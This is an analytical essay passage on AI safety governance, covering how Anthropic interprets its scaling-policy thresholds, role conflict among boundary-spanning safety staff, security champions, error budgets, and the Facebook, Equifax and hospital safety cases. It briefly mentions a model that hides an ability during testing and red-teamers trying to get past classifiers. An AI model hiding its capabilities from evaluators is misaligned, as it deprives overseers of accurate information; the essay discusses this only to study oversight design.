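The difference is large. In the company's example of ordinary progress, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled only if that gain comes in one year. If AI makes researchers productive enough to achieve two years of algorithmic improvement in one, algorithms become nine times as efficient, but computing power still only triples. The total gain is 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of ordinary progress. A reader who thought the threshold referred to productivity would say that the model had crossed it, but Anthropic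 would say that it had not.

In July Anthropic resolved another ambiguity by deciding that a model does not cross the threshold if progress stays constant or slows down, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Its reason was that help from AI might merely continue to offset a slowdown from other causes. The company wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI progress feeds on itself, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

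Anthropic's reasons are coherent, and publishing them lets outsiders check the reasoning. Still, in both the April and July clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading of the threshold that is harder for a model to meet. Version 3.0 had also dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached it. That timing alone proves little, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. But outsiders will struggle to tell an honest refinement from a convenient one when the same company writes the threshold, interprets it and tests its own models against it.

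Ambiguity also affects who decides. Under Anthropic's policy, the responsible scaling officer makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means, but the board, in consultation with the trust, must approve changes to the text. The officer can therefore settle a question by interpreting a vague phrase, without the board approval that new wording would need.

### A promise that readers understood differently

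The February rewrite also changed what Anthropic would do if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy implied the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Many people took this as a binding promise, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could easily think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

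The two readings may have helped the policy gain support, since people who wanted a firm promise and people who wanted an exit could both accept it. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This fits the idea that loose wording aids adoption but doesn't establish it, since other companies may have copied Anthropic's framework only because it was the first one published. The later effect of the two readings is clearer. When Anthropic removed the implied promise, some readers lost trust in its commitments, while others replied that the promise had always been conditional.

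Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. If it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The second reason points to a dilemma for any threshold that a company applies to itself. Staff are tempted to find that a model falls just short if crossing the threshold would have serious consequences for the company. With milder consequences, they can report the result honestly, but the report may not change much. Anthropic moved some way toward honest reporting when it turned several of the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and introduced risk reports, in which it has to explain why it went ahead. Williams and Freund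 judged this better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow, but they were concerned that it makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

A company can also keep the costly consequence and give the judgment to someone with less to lose.

### Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's board and trust normally just receive the decisions of the chief executive and the scaling officer. They must also approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

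Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide alone that the omissions are serious enough. The policy doesn't list who can decide that a model has crossed the threshold. It requires review if "we conclude" that one has, with "we" meaning Anthropic. The trust can ask for a review anyway, and reviewers can publish their disagreement, but neither can rule that the model has crossed the threshold. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

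A company can sometimes apply a burdensome rule to itself. Anthropic introduced demanding protections against weapons misuse and model theft under its old policy, and kept them after rewriting the policy. The chief executive and the scaling officer are also not simply members of a launch team, although the chief executive has to answer for the company's commercial results. Independence is a matter of degree, and it won't help much if the launch team chooses the tests or controls the evidence the independent person sees. Reliability engineers at software companies avoid some of this trouble with error budgets, which set an acceptable amount of service failure in advance, but counting failed requests is much easier than measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

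These cases lead to the prediction that a threshold will bind only if someone other than the launch team decides whether a model has crossed it. The effect should be strongest for borderline results. A launch team may concede when the evidence is overwhelming, but when the result is something like nine plans against four, it can choose the reading that keeps the release on schedule.

A developer could test this by collecting borderline results from past releases, removing the models' names, and asking two groups to judge them against the same written threshold. One group would be staff preparing a launch, and the other would be equally qualified people with no stake in it. Both groups would also judge the results for the model being launched, with the launch staff knowing that a finding against it would delay the launch. If the launch staff are as willing to place their own model over the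 threshold as the anonymous models, and agree with the independent group about both sets of results, the prediction is wrong.

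## Why is the role hard on the people who hold it?

When a program manager takes a borderline test result to a launch team, the safety researchers want a warning strong enough to delay the release, and the launch engineers want help keeping their date. Whichever group loses will remember it, and the program manager will need both groups again at the next launch. Organizational researchers call this role conflict, the strain on a person when two groups expect incompatible things of them.

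In *Organizational Stress*, Kahn and colleagues (1964) made role conflict measurable. They surveyed American workers and interviewed people at industrial firms, along with the colleagues who made demands on them, or "role senders". Interviewing both groups helped them check whether workers who felt torn actually faced conflicting demands. Workers who faced more conflict, or who were less sure what others expected of them, were less satisfied with their jobs. People whose role senders were more varied also experienced more strain.

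People at organizational boundaries reported more strain, partly because they answer to outsiders as well as to people in their own department. They have little power over these outsiders and can't expect them to understand the pressures inside the department. An engineer in the middle of a department mostly answers to people with the same manager and similar priorities. The link between conflict and dissatisfaction could partly run the other way, since an unhappy worker may notice more conflict.

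### What negotiators and purchasing managers can teach

Labor negotiators face an extreme version of the problem. In *Boundary Roles*, Druckman traces the concept to Walton and McKersie's model of bargaining, in which negotiators feel pulled between their opponent's expectations and those of their own party. Negotiators therefore have to watch the other side for signs of movement while keeping track of what their own side wants.

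In a 1992 study of labor negotiators, Friedman and Podolny found that several people can divide the boundary role. For example, one person can speak for the group while another brings information back. Dividing the role changes the conflict because the incompatible demands no longer all fall on one person.

An AI company could similarly ask one person to present safety findings to the launch team and another to explain the launch team's constraints to safety researchers. Each would have a clearer loyalty, but the two might argue with each other and miss compromises, such as a restricted release, that someone who knew both sides well would see.

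A boundary spanner's freedom to act matters too. In *Free to Be Trusted?*, Perrone, Zaheer and McEvily (2003) studied 119 buyer-supplier relationships, using data from both the purchasing manager and the supplier's representative. Suppliers placed more trust in purchasing managers who had more freedom to interpret their own jobs. The researchers measured this freedom by the purchasing function's influence, the manager's tenure, and a "clan culture", which guides people through shared values more than detailed rules.

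Perrone and colleagues argue that a manager with discretion can make a promise and keep it. Suppliers can also learn about the manager's motives from his or her choices, whereas they learn little about the motives of a manager who only follows orders. If a program manager at an AI company has to ask a superior before agreeing to anything, the launch engineers will probably learn to treat every agreement as provisional. But suppliers want to make a sale, so the study can't show whether discretion would preserve trust in someone who often brings reasons not to ship.

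### Persuasion as unpaid work

The closest studies of these pressures at technology companies are of responsible-AI staff, who try to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable. These staff usually have to persuade product teams to change models the teams control. Most of the interviews took place between 2019 and 2022, so they describe an earlier stage of the industry.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd did ethnographic fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Fifteen of the interviewees were team leaders or senior staff with some responsibility for ethics. These "ethics owners" had to bring outside criticism of the industry into the company and turn it into procedures that fitted how the company already worked. They disagreed about where they belonged in the hierarchy, including whether to report to a technical executive or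 to one who dealt with the outside world. They also had to make their procedures attractive. One research leader explained that people would ignore a step they saw as a worthless roadblock, "because they don't have to".

Many people did this persuading on top of another job. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were heading for release, and the company created a full-time team only after seeing the results. Some volunteers then had trouble explaining the work in their performance evaluations.

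In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) examined the work more closely through interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies. One machine-learning engineer at a small consultancy kept getting the same questions from colleagues and used spare time to write a short course on fairness. The company made it standard training for new employees. Keeping the course current sometimes took several major revisions in a week, but managers usually overlooked this kind of work. A designer who scheduled a second fairness workshop had to deal with a data scientist who thought the first had settled the matter.

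To persuade engineers, boundary spanners may also have to use terms they don't believe in. One product manager scored models from 1 to 10 because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another always showed engineers something quantitative but doubted that numbers were the best way to represent fairness. This is also a form of role conflict, because the measure that persuades engineers may misrepresent the problem the boundary spanner is trying to explain.

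### When influence depends on who likes you

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at companies with about 6,000 employees or more. Four worked in machine learning but not on responsible AI, and their interviews helped show how others saw the ethics staff. Product teams were mostly friendly, and many said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff usually had no authority to require changes, so the outcome depended on personal relationships.

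Dave, a pseudonymous participant in a study by Ali and colleagues, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented results. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Ayesha needed engineers to answer her messages but said "you can't ping them too much." Ethics staff put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or frustrated. This is an understandable way to conserve goodwill, but it could leave the riskiest products with the least scrutiny.

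Reorganizations can suddenly end these relationships. An intern called James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that personal networks may reach few people.

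One data scientist in the 2023 study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues found a way to rely less on goodwill. The company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, but it required every product team to complete a privacy questionnaire before a launch. The data scientist allied with the privacy team and added fairness questions to its form, so no one had to persuade product teams to answer them. People from other teams then began asking to work on fairness. The data scientist still wanted a separate assessment eventually and doubted that the arrangement would last. The tactic also requires an established process to attach the questions to, and everyone who reported using it worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees.

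### Who bears the risk

Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because he expected to be the person who found a serious problem around the time of a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, with no protection that he could see. He also thought companies often left such warnings to people too junior to make the decision.

Even without retaliation, time spent on an ethics problem can hurt someone's career, because companies tend to evaluate staff on measures such as revenue, user activity and launches. Success is also hard to prove. As Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch. Someone who prevented a harmful release has to ask a manager to give credit for something that didn't happen, while an engineer can point to a feature that customers use.

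Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought that staff from marginalized groups faced more pressure to speak up and more risk when they did, and many mentioned the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. The engineer who wrote the fairness course, a woman of color, was uncomfortable lecturing colleagues about why fairness should be a priority. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) similarly describes emotional fatigue that is worse for professionals from marginalized groups, and recommends making ethical discussion part of ordinary work.

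Formal complaint channels don't necessarily remove the risk of speaking up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The company's employment policies might offer more protection, but an employee would have to know about that protection and trust it before relying on it.

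### What has changed since the early interviews

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, is the most thorough check on these findings. Early studies mostly described individual advocates who improvised. Studies published since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and review committees, and some companies now count good documentation in performance evaluations. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

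AI developers now advertise paid jobs connecting teams, so the picture of people doing this work entirely in their spare time is partly out of date. But Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that organizational support remains uneven and that staff with official responsibility often lack training. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), which reviews some of the same research, describes frequent pushback from leaders when employees argue for more responsible technology. Paying people for this work makes persuasion a recognized job, but it doesn't give them any more power over a launch.

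Even the 2026 review is a limited guide to current conditions, because it covers papers only up to August 2025, and many of those report interviews from years earlier. It also relies heavily on what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

### Which strains could managers remove?

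Kahn and colleagues distinguished personal, interpersonal and organizational sources of role stress. Newton and Keenan's *Role stress reexamined* later applied the same division to young professional engineers. The division is useful here because similar complaints can have different causes. A program manager who dreads launch meetings may be anxious by temperament, have a hostile counterpart, or be responsible for a result that somebody else controls.

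Managers who fully supported the role could count persuasion in performance reviews, settle the reporting line, protect people who raise concerns and involve ethics staff before the launch date is fixed. In the interviews by Ali and colleagues, ethics staff had better experiences when product teams consulted them early, while there was still time to change the design. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, and they usually liked the arrangement. This suggests that weak management support, rather than the job itself, caused much of the strain they described.

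Some strain would remain, because the safety team would still want more testing, the launch team would still want to ship, and the program manager would still have to bring bad news to people whose help they need next month. Managers can make this easier by dividing the role or having someone else make the final decision, so that the program manager can report a dangerous result without also having to impose the delay. Dave faced both kinds of strain, since someone had to deliver the warning and his employer chose to leave it to a person without protection.

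The interviews can't show how much each cause contributes. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in organizational barriers, which probably encouraged complaints about management. None of the four interview studies compared ethics staff with, for example, program managers who coordinate ordinary software launches and may also face impossible deadlines and constant reorganizations.

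The participants also chose to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. For the second round of workshops in the 2023 fairness study, 42 people responded to the recruitment call and six attended. This could bias the findings in either direction, because people with grievances may be keener to talk, while those with the worst experiences may have left the industry or signed agreements that prevent them from talking.

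Few participants seem to have worked at frontier developers, although the studies don't name employers. Evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon may get an executive's attention faster than evidence of unequal error rates, but acting on it may also cost the company far more. The interviews are therefore evidence that persuasion without authority is tiring and unreliable, but weaker evidence that safety staff at frontier developers are under as much strain as the participants.

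### When the person leaves

If a boundary spanner's influence rests on personal relationships, it should be fragile, because it can be lost when that person leaves, and people who experience role conflict are more likely to leave. *Role Stress*, QIC-WD's summary of research for the child-welfare workforce, reports that meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) have found a moderate link between role conflict and the intention to quit, and a modest one with actually quitting. Among mental health professionals, role conflict also has a moderate link with burnout. These correlations come from other occupations, but they suggest that a company may be most likely to lose a boundary spanner where the role is hardest to fill.

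When people leave these roles, some of their work lasts longer than the rest. The fairness questions on the privacy form can stay useful after the data scientist who added them leaves, as long as someone still reads the answers. The engineer's training course would also remain, but it would soon go out of date. The organization would lose Dave's knowledge of whom to invite to a meeting if he left.

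The prediction is that a boundary-spanning role that depends on one person's goodwill will collapse when that person leaves, even if the company keeps the job title and hires a capable successor. A developer could test this by counting how many safety findings reached launch teams in time to affect a release, and how many led to a change, in the six months before and after each departure. It would then compare roles that depended on one person's contacts with roles that had written rights to information, a place in launch meetings and a deputy both teams already knew. If both kinds of role kept their influence equally well, the prediction would be wrong. Departures for unrelated reasons, such as parental leave, would be the fairest test, since some people resign because the company has already stopped listening to them.

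## What has security engineering learned about placing security staff in product teams?

Software companies have long faced a version of the problem that AI developers now have. Product teams want to ship features, while security specialists look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. In the past, a central security team reviewed each product shortly before release. If the reviewers found, three days before launch, that an online shop stored customers' passwords as readable text, the repair would affect the login page, the database and every program that read from it, and the developers who wrote those parts would have moved on to other work. The company would have to delay the launch or ship a product it knew to be unsafe, and the developers would come to associate the reviewers with late bad news.

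*DASP* (2022), a framework for getting developers to adopt security practices, describes how developers tend to resent a security team's involvement in technical decisions when the organization imposes it, partly because security adds work to their routine. But they are willing to adopt new practices if they can shadow specialists handling real problems.

Central teams were also too small to know most of the products well. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a long-running study of how firms organize software security. The 130 firms in Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) had about 3,600 people in their software security groups, 270,000 developers and 97,000 applications. That is one specialist for every 75 developers and 27 applications.

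Firms responded by putting security knowledge inside the product teams. Some appointed security champions, developers who also promote security in their own team and connect the team with security specialists. Others embedded full-time security engineers. Champions already know the code and have their colleagues' trust, much like Allen's gatekeepers, but have to fit security around other duties. Embedded engineers have the time and expertise but must earn their colleagues' trust. Either can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. Many firms also keep a central security group. The 130 firms had about 7,500 champions, roughly twice as many as specialists.

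### How many firms have champions, and do they help?

In Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), the latest edition, 55 of 111 organizations, or about half, had a program to create or expand a group of champions. In the previous edition the figure was 67 of 121 firms, or 55 percent, according to the scorecard in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. The participants change from one edition to the next, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that firms are giving up on champions. Participating firms probably also care more about security than most.

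Champions have not replaced formal control over releases. In the previous edition, 69 firms required security staff to sign off on software before release, slightly more than had champions. Security checkpoints were far more common, with 109 of the 121 firms having them, but only 72 enforced them and tracked exceptions.

Firms with champions score higher on the study's scale. Information Security Buzz reports that in the study's previous edition, 90 percent of firms in the top-scoring fifth had a champions program, compared with 32 percent in the bottom fifth. Synopsys, which published the study before Black Duck, said the decision to run such a program had "a measurable impact" on scores.

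The BSIMM data don't show that champions programs make software more secure. A firm's score counts the security activities it carries out, and running a champions program is one of them. Older security programs also tend to score higher and are more likely to have champions. The 2023 report acknowledges that the data can't separate cause from effect. More importantly, a firm can carry out many activities and still ship insecure software. Assessors learn about the activities through interviews. McGraw, who helped create the study, describes it in *BSIMM* as a reflection of software security and not a "how to" guide.

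### What happened after one group's training

Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017), in *Can security become a routine?*, observed a software development group during and after an attempt to improve its security. Consultants tested the group's product, reported the vulnerabilities they found and trained the developers.

The developers came to understand security better but did not change their routines. They dealt with the reported vulnerabilities while stabilizing the product, and developed new features as before. For example, a group like this might repair a page that let customers read one another's invoices, then plan a new payment page without asking who should be able to see its data. Security stayed "intangible" in feature development, so developers had no specific security task to plan, schedule or finish.

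The group's members acknowledged that they needed to change, yet they defended the structure that prevented it. Security had no place in how they decided what to build next. This is hard to explain as a failure of communication, because the consultants had found real flaws, the developers understood them, and nobody seems to have disputed that security mattered. The consultants offered expertise and then left, whereas Dominique, at the French insurer that Levina and Vaast studied, succeeded partly because he changed how headquarters staff worked.

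A champion should have a better chance because they are present when the team plans its features. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (2021) makes this case for agile teams, which plan and build software in short cycles. These teams often give security low priority or can't see how it applies to their project, so someone inside the team has to promote it as they would any other innovation.

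But being on the team doesn't give a champion time or authority. Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021), in *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, interviewed 12 people who promoted users' privacy within development teams. The common obstacles were a culture hostile to privacy, conflicts with other priorities, poor tools, technical complexity and unclear measures of success. Without clear measures, champions can also struggle to get credit for their work, as with the ethics staff at technology companies.

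More recent interviews suggest that software companies haven't solved these problems. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts at 12 companies in the German software industry. The experts blamed high complexity, low security awareness and unsuitable processes, all made worse by a shortage of skilled staff. A champions program can spread a few specialists' knowledge further, but it still needs them to train the champions and answer their questions.

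Companies also have to decide how many security decisions to leave to each team. *Balancing Autonomy and Control* proposes giving mature teams more freedom over security, while also considering how risky their product is. These two considerations would often conflict at an AI developer, because the most capable team may be building the most dangerous model. If the company relaxed its checks because that team was skilled, it would be relaxing them where a mistake could do the most harm.

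Black Duck (2026) reports that short lessons, delivered when developers need them, are replacing multi-day courses. The share of organizations studied that offer security advice through open chat channels rose from 31 to 41 percent. This shift is consistent with Poller and colleagues' finding that a course can leave everyday work unchanged, though nobody has shown that chat channels do better.

AI is also changing how champions can improve security. They work mainly by improving their colleagues' habits, which matter less when an AI system writes the code. More firms now rank risks to decide where AI-generated code is safe to use, and more add custom rules to their automated review tools to catch flaws typical of such code. A champion may soon achieve more by writing these rules than by persuading colleagues.

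None of these studies compared the number of flaws shipped by similar teams with and without champions. The field evidence explains fairly well why outside training fails, but it is much weaker support for the idea that champions succeed.

### Error budgets: agreeing in advance when to stop

Security champions have to persuade people. Reliability engineers at Google, who keep its services running, have a similar conflict with developers, because any new release may break a service. They developed the error budget to rely less on persuasion. Both sides agree beforehand how much failure they will tolerate over a given period and what will happen if the service exceeds that limit.

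They begin by choosing a reliability target below 100 percent. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google engineer explains that each further gain in reliability costs far more than the last, while users notice less and less difference. A common target is for the service to work 99.9 percent of the time, which leaves an error budget of 43.2 minutes of downtime every 30 days. Under the simplest rule, releases stop once that budget is used up.

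Services can also fail on only some requests, so engineers often count failed requests instead of minutes. In an example from Google Cloud, a service with a 99.9 percent target normally fails on 0.05 percent of requests, which uses up half the budget. The remaining half is equivalent to 21.6 minutes of total failure. A faulty release that made another 1 percent of requests fail would use that up in 36 hours.

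In Google Cloud's example, the response grows stronger as the problem gets worse. An automatic alert warns the reliability engineers that the service may miss its target. If they can't protect it alone, they call in the developers. If the 30-day error budget runs out and nobody has found the root cause, the reliability engineers block releases.

The rule changes developers' incentives as well as engineers' powers. Developers who release carelessly will lose the chance to release later, so they have their own reasons to test. If they have budget left, they can take a risk without arguing about it. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, stresses that the policy is not a punishment and that "halting change is undesirable". The sample policy also names an author, reviewer and approver, and sets its own review date. An engineer who blocks a release is therefore applying terms the company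 has already approved, which should reduce the role conflict a program manager feels when asking for a delay.

An AI developer would struggle to write an equivalent rule for its gravest risks, because a computer can count failed requests but can't measure how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack. Even with a clear definition of failure, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a single failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The hypothetical developer with nine workable plans against four had tested only 40 people.

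A game can also be offline for 43 minutes a month without lasting damage, but no company could accept even a small number of weapons attacks each month. Stopping releases may not help much either. It protects a web service because new releases are a common cause of outages, but a dangerous model that customers already have remains dangerous while the next release is on hold.

Some parts of AI safety come closer. A developer could have testers try to get past a classifier 1,000 times a week, and agree that if more than ten attempts succeed, engineers will stop adding features until they have fixed it. The launch team shouldn't choose the attempts, since it could pick ones that are easy to block. The failure rate could still mislead, because attackers share what works and thousands of people may soon be using a single successful method.

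### Facebook disperses its security team

In 2018 Facebook moved its security specialists into product and engineering teams and chose not to replace Alex Stamos, the chief security officer who had led them. Stamos had disagreed with colleagues about how the company disclosed Russia's misuse of its platform. According to New York Times reporting summarized by The Daily Beast, Stamos wanted to disclose more and also disagreed with organizational changes ahead of that year's US midterm elections. The Times had reported in March that Stamos would leave. Fortune (2018) repeated the Times's account in August that Facebook had restructured the security team over Stamos's objections and that the team had shrunk from 120 people to three.

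In a May 2018 reorganization, Facebook put security in the same division as advertising and growth (Fortune, 2018). The division's leader, Javier Olivan, had previously run the growth team. For privacy, by contrast, Facebook kept a chief privacy officer, whose team it expected to grow from 40 people to 120, and created a product division of about 300. The European Union's new privacy law took effect that month, which may help explain why Facebook kept a strong central privacy organization.

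Stamos left in August for a position at Stanford University. A Facebook spokesperson said the company was not naming a successor because it had embedded its security staff to "better address the emerging security threats we face", according to Axios' *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year* (2018). The company said it would keep evaluating which structure worked best.

Facebook had a serious reason to move security specialists closer to its products. Attackers abuse particular features, and a specialist who works with the people building a feature can spot the danger earlier than a reviewer outside the team. But at the same time, the company removed the one executive whose main job was to speak for security.

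A senior security executive matters most for problems that don't belong to any one product. A foreign influence campaign can use pages, advertisements and private groups at the same time, and an engineer embedded in one of those teams may see only part of it. That engineer also can't decide how much the company should tell the public. In an internal memo from March, Stamos urged Facebook to put less weight on short-term growth and to "pick sides" on clear moral questions. That argument would be hard to make from inside a division that is also responsible for growth. OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety and research under one vice president raises a similar concern.

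It is much less clear whether Facebook's products became less secure. Later in 2018 the company disclosed a breach that exposed tens of millions of accounts, but the timing doesn't show that the reorganization contributed. ITPro's *Facebook restructures security teams, displacing over 2 dozen employees* describes a later restructuring in which Facebook sought software engineers to automate security work that people had been doing. Automation, new staff and new kinds of attack would complicate any comparison of the company's security before and after 2018.

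### Equifax keeps security at a distance

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had nearly the opposite arrangement. In 2017 attackers stole personal information about roughly 148 million people. They entered through a known flaw that Equifax had left unrepaired for 145 days in Struts, a software package for building web applications. They then found a file of unencrypted user names and passwords. The attack lasted 76 days. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic that should have revealed the theft, but its digital certificate had expired 19 months before anyone discovered the breach, according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*.

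In December 2018 the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published the results of a 14-month investigation into the Equifax breach. Among other things, they criticized the company's chain of command. Susan Mauldin, the chief security officer, reported to the chief legal officer, while David Webb, the chief information officer, ran the computer systems. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*, the report called this split an "accountability gap" because it separated responsibility for security from responsibility for operating the systems.

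About ten years earlier, according to SANS, a security training organization, Equifax's security chief had reported to the chief information officer, but the two couldn't work together, so the company moved the security chief under the legal department. When Webb and Mauldin later took over the two posts, the company kept this arrangement.

In routine work, Equifax's security staff could decide that a flaw needed urgent repair, but the people who had to install the repair answered to a different executive. Richard Smith, the former chief executive, told Congress that the breach happened largely because an employee didn't forward an email directing staff to fix the flaw. That employee may have made a mistake, but a sound process wouldn't have depended on one email. The House report also makes Smith's explanation look incomplete. Fortune (2018) noted the report's finding that a 2015 internal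 audit had already revealed significant deficiencies in how Equifax repaired known flaws. The company had also let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring critical parts of the business, and SecurityWeek reports that the investigators linked this to unclear lines of authority.

In Carlile's terms, the boundary at Equifax was simple. The company only had to transfer an instruction to the right person and check that the repair had happened. Nobody needed to reconcile competing interpretations of the flaw or redesign anyone's work. A security engineer working alongside the systems staff might have noticed that nobody had repaired the flaw.

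SANS calls the reporting line the "ultimate reason" for the breach, which is too strong. The House investigators also blamed rapid growth, which had left Equifax with complicated old systems that it couldn't secure. They already knew about the breach when they looked for its causes, and they did not compare Equifax with companies that had the same reporting line and no breach. A security chief who reports to the chief information officer may also find it harder to criticize how that executive runs the systems, so moving the post would have replaced one weakness with another. The committee's Democrats put more emphasis in their own report on the need for stronger laws.

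Having specialists close to its products was not enough at Facebook, which had no chief security officer. Equifax did have one, but that was not enough either when her staff had little connection to the people running the systems.

### What carries over to AI safety

Security staff and product teams usually both want to keep attackers out, because a break-in hurts the product as well as its users. The security specialist typically asks developers to build the same feature more safely. In AI, the dangerous ability can be the feature itself, such as a model's excellence at finding software flaws, so a safety specialist may have to ask for a weaker product or none at all. Security champions have less experience with that kind of request.

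Security specialists also know most of the flaws they are looking for. One classic mistake lets a user see someone else's records by changing a number in a web address, and a developer can learn the standard test and repair in an afternoon. No comparable lesson would teach an AI engineer to recognize a model that hides an ability during testing. A part-time safety champion could apply established checks but would need specialists for anything new.

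Security teams also get feedback faster than AI safety teams do, at least when their monitoring works. Automated tools can test each change to a program within minutes, and developers can usually repair a flaw after release. But Equifax missed an attack for 76 days because of an expired certificate. An AI company may never learn that its model helped someone prepare an attack, or may learn only after people have died.

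The comparison therefore works best for the AI safety problems most like security, such as stopping outsiders from stealing a model or getting past its classifiers, and worst for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Security's failures apply to AI safety more than its successes do. The developers Poller and colleagues studied had good training, confirmed flaws in their software and a shared belief that they should change, yet they kept their old routines. Capability researchers who receive a disputed finding about an uncertain danger have less reason to change their routines.

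Software firms needed security champions partly because each specialist had dozens of applications to cover. A frontier AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year, so a central safety team can examine every one and has less need to recruit part-time helpers for the final review. The stronger reason to embed safety staff is that capability teams choose training data and methods months before there is a finished model to review.

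## What do hospital and laboratory safety officers show?

Hospitals also employ people to find dangers in the work of colleagues who outrank them. Infection control nurses track how often surgeons' patients get infections, and pharmacists check what doctors prescribe. The harm these staff try to prevent happens every week, so researchers can compare how much of it occurs with and without them.

### Fewer infections, fewer prescribing errors

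In the 1950s and 1960s, staphylococcal infections spread through American hospitals. Some hospitals began looking for infections systematically. Several studies in the 1970s suggested that this reduced infections, but those studies had no control groups, according to *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries*.

A much larger test, the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial (hospital-acquired) Infection Control, or SENIC, compared infection rates in a representative sample of American hospitals in 1970 and in 1975–76 (Haley et al., 1985). Effective programs had one infection control nurse for every 250 beds, a physician trained in infection control, organized surveillance, and a system for reporting infection rates to surgeons. These programs cut infections by 32 percent, while infections rose by 18 percent in hospitals without them. A *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS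 multisociety position paper* still uses the 32 percent figure to argue for better staffing.

None of these components let a nurse stop an operation. The reports to surgeons may have helped because it is harder for a surgeon to dismiss an infection rate that has doubled since last year as bad luck than a single infected wound.

Haley and colleagues did not assign programs to hospitals at random. They adjusted for other differences between hospitals, but a hospital that pays for nurses, a physician and a reporting system may also be more careful in ways that nobody recorded. The 32 percent figure is for the whole package, which few hospitals had, so it doesn't show how much the nurse alone contributed.

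Hospital pharmacists often see a doctor's order only after it is written, with little idea of the reasoning behind it. Leape and colleagues (1999) tested the effect of involving a pharmacist earlier. In one intensive care unit at a large teaching hospital, a senior pharmacist joined the morning rounds, where the team decides on each patient's treatment, and stayed on call for the rest of the day. Preventable harm from drug orders fell from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient days, while the rate in a comparison unit barely changed. Doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. *The roles and patterns of critical care pharmacists* cites the drop in harm in favor of pharmacists attending rounds.

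The trial covered one unit in one hospital, and the comparison unit treated heart patients, who need different drugs. A less experienced pharmacist might also have achieved less. But Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues also found fewer errors and less harm in the Netherlands, where pharmacists had no well-established role in intensive care teams (*On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, 2010).

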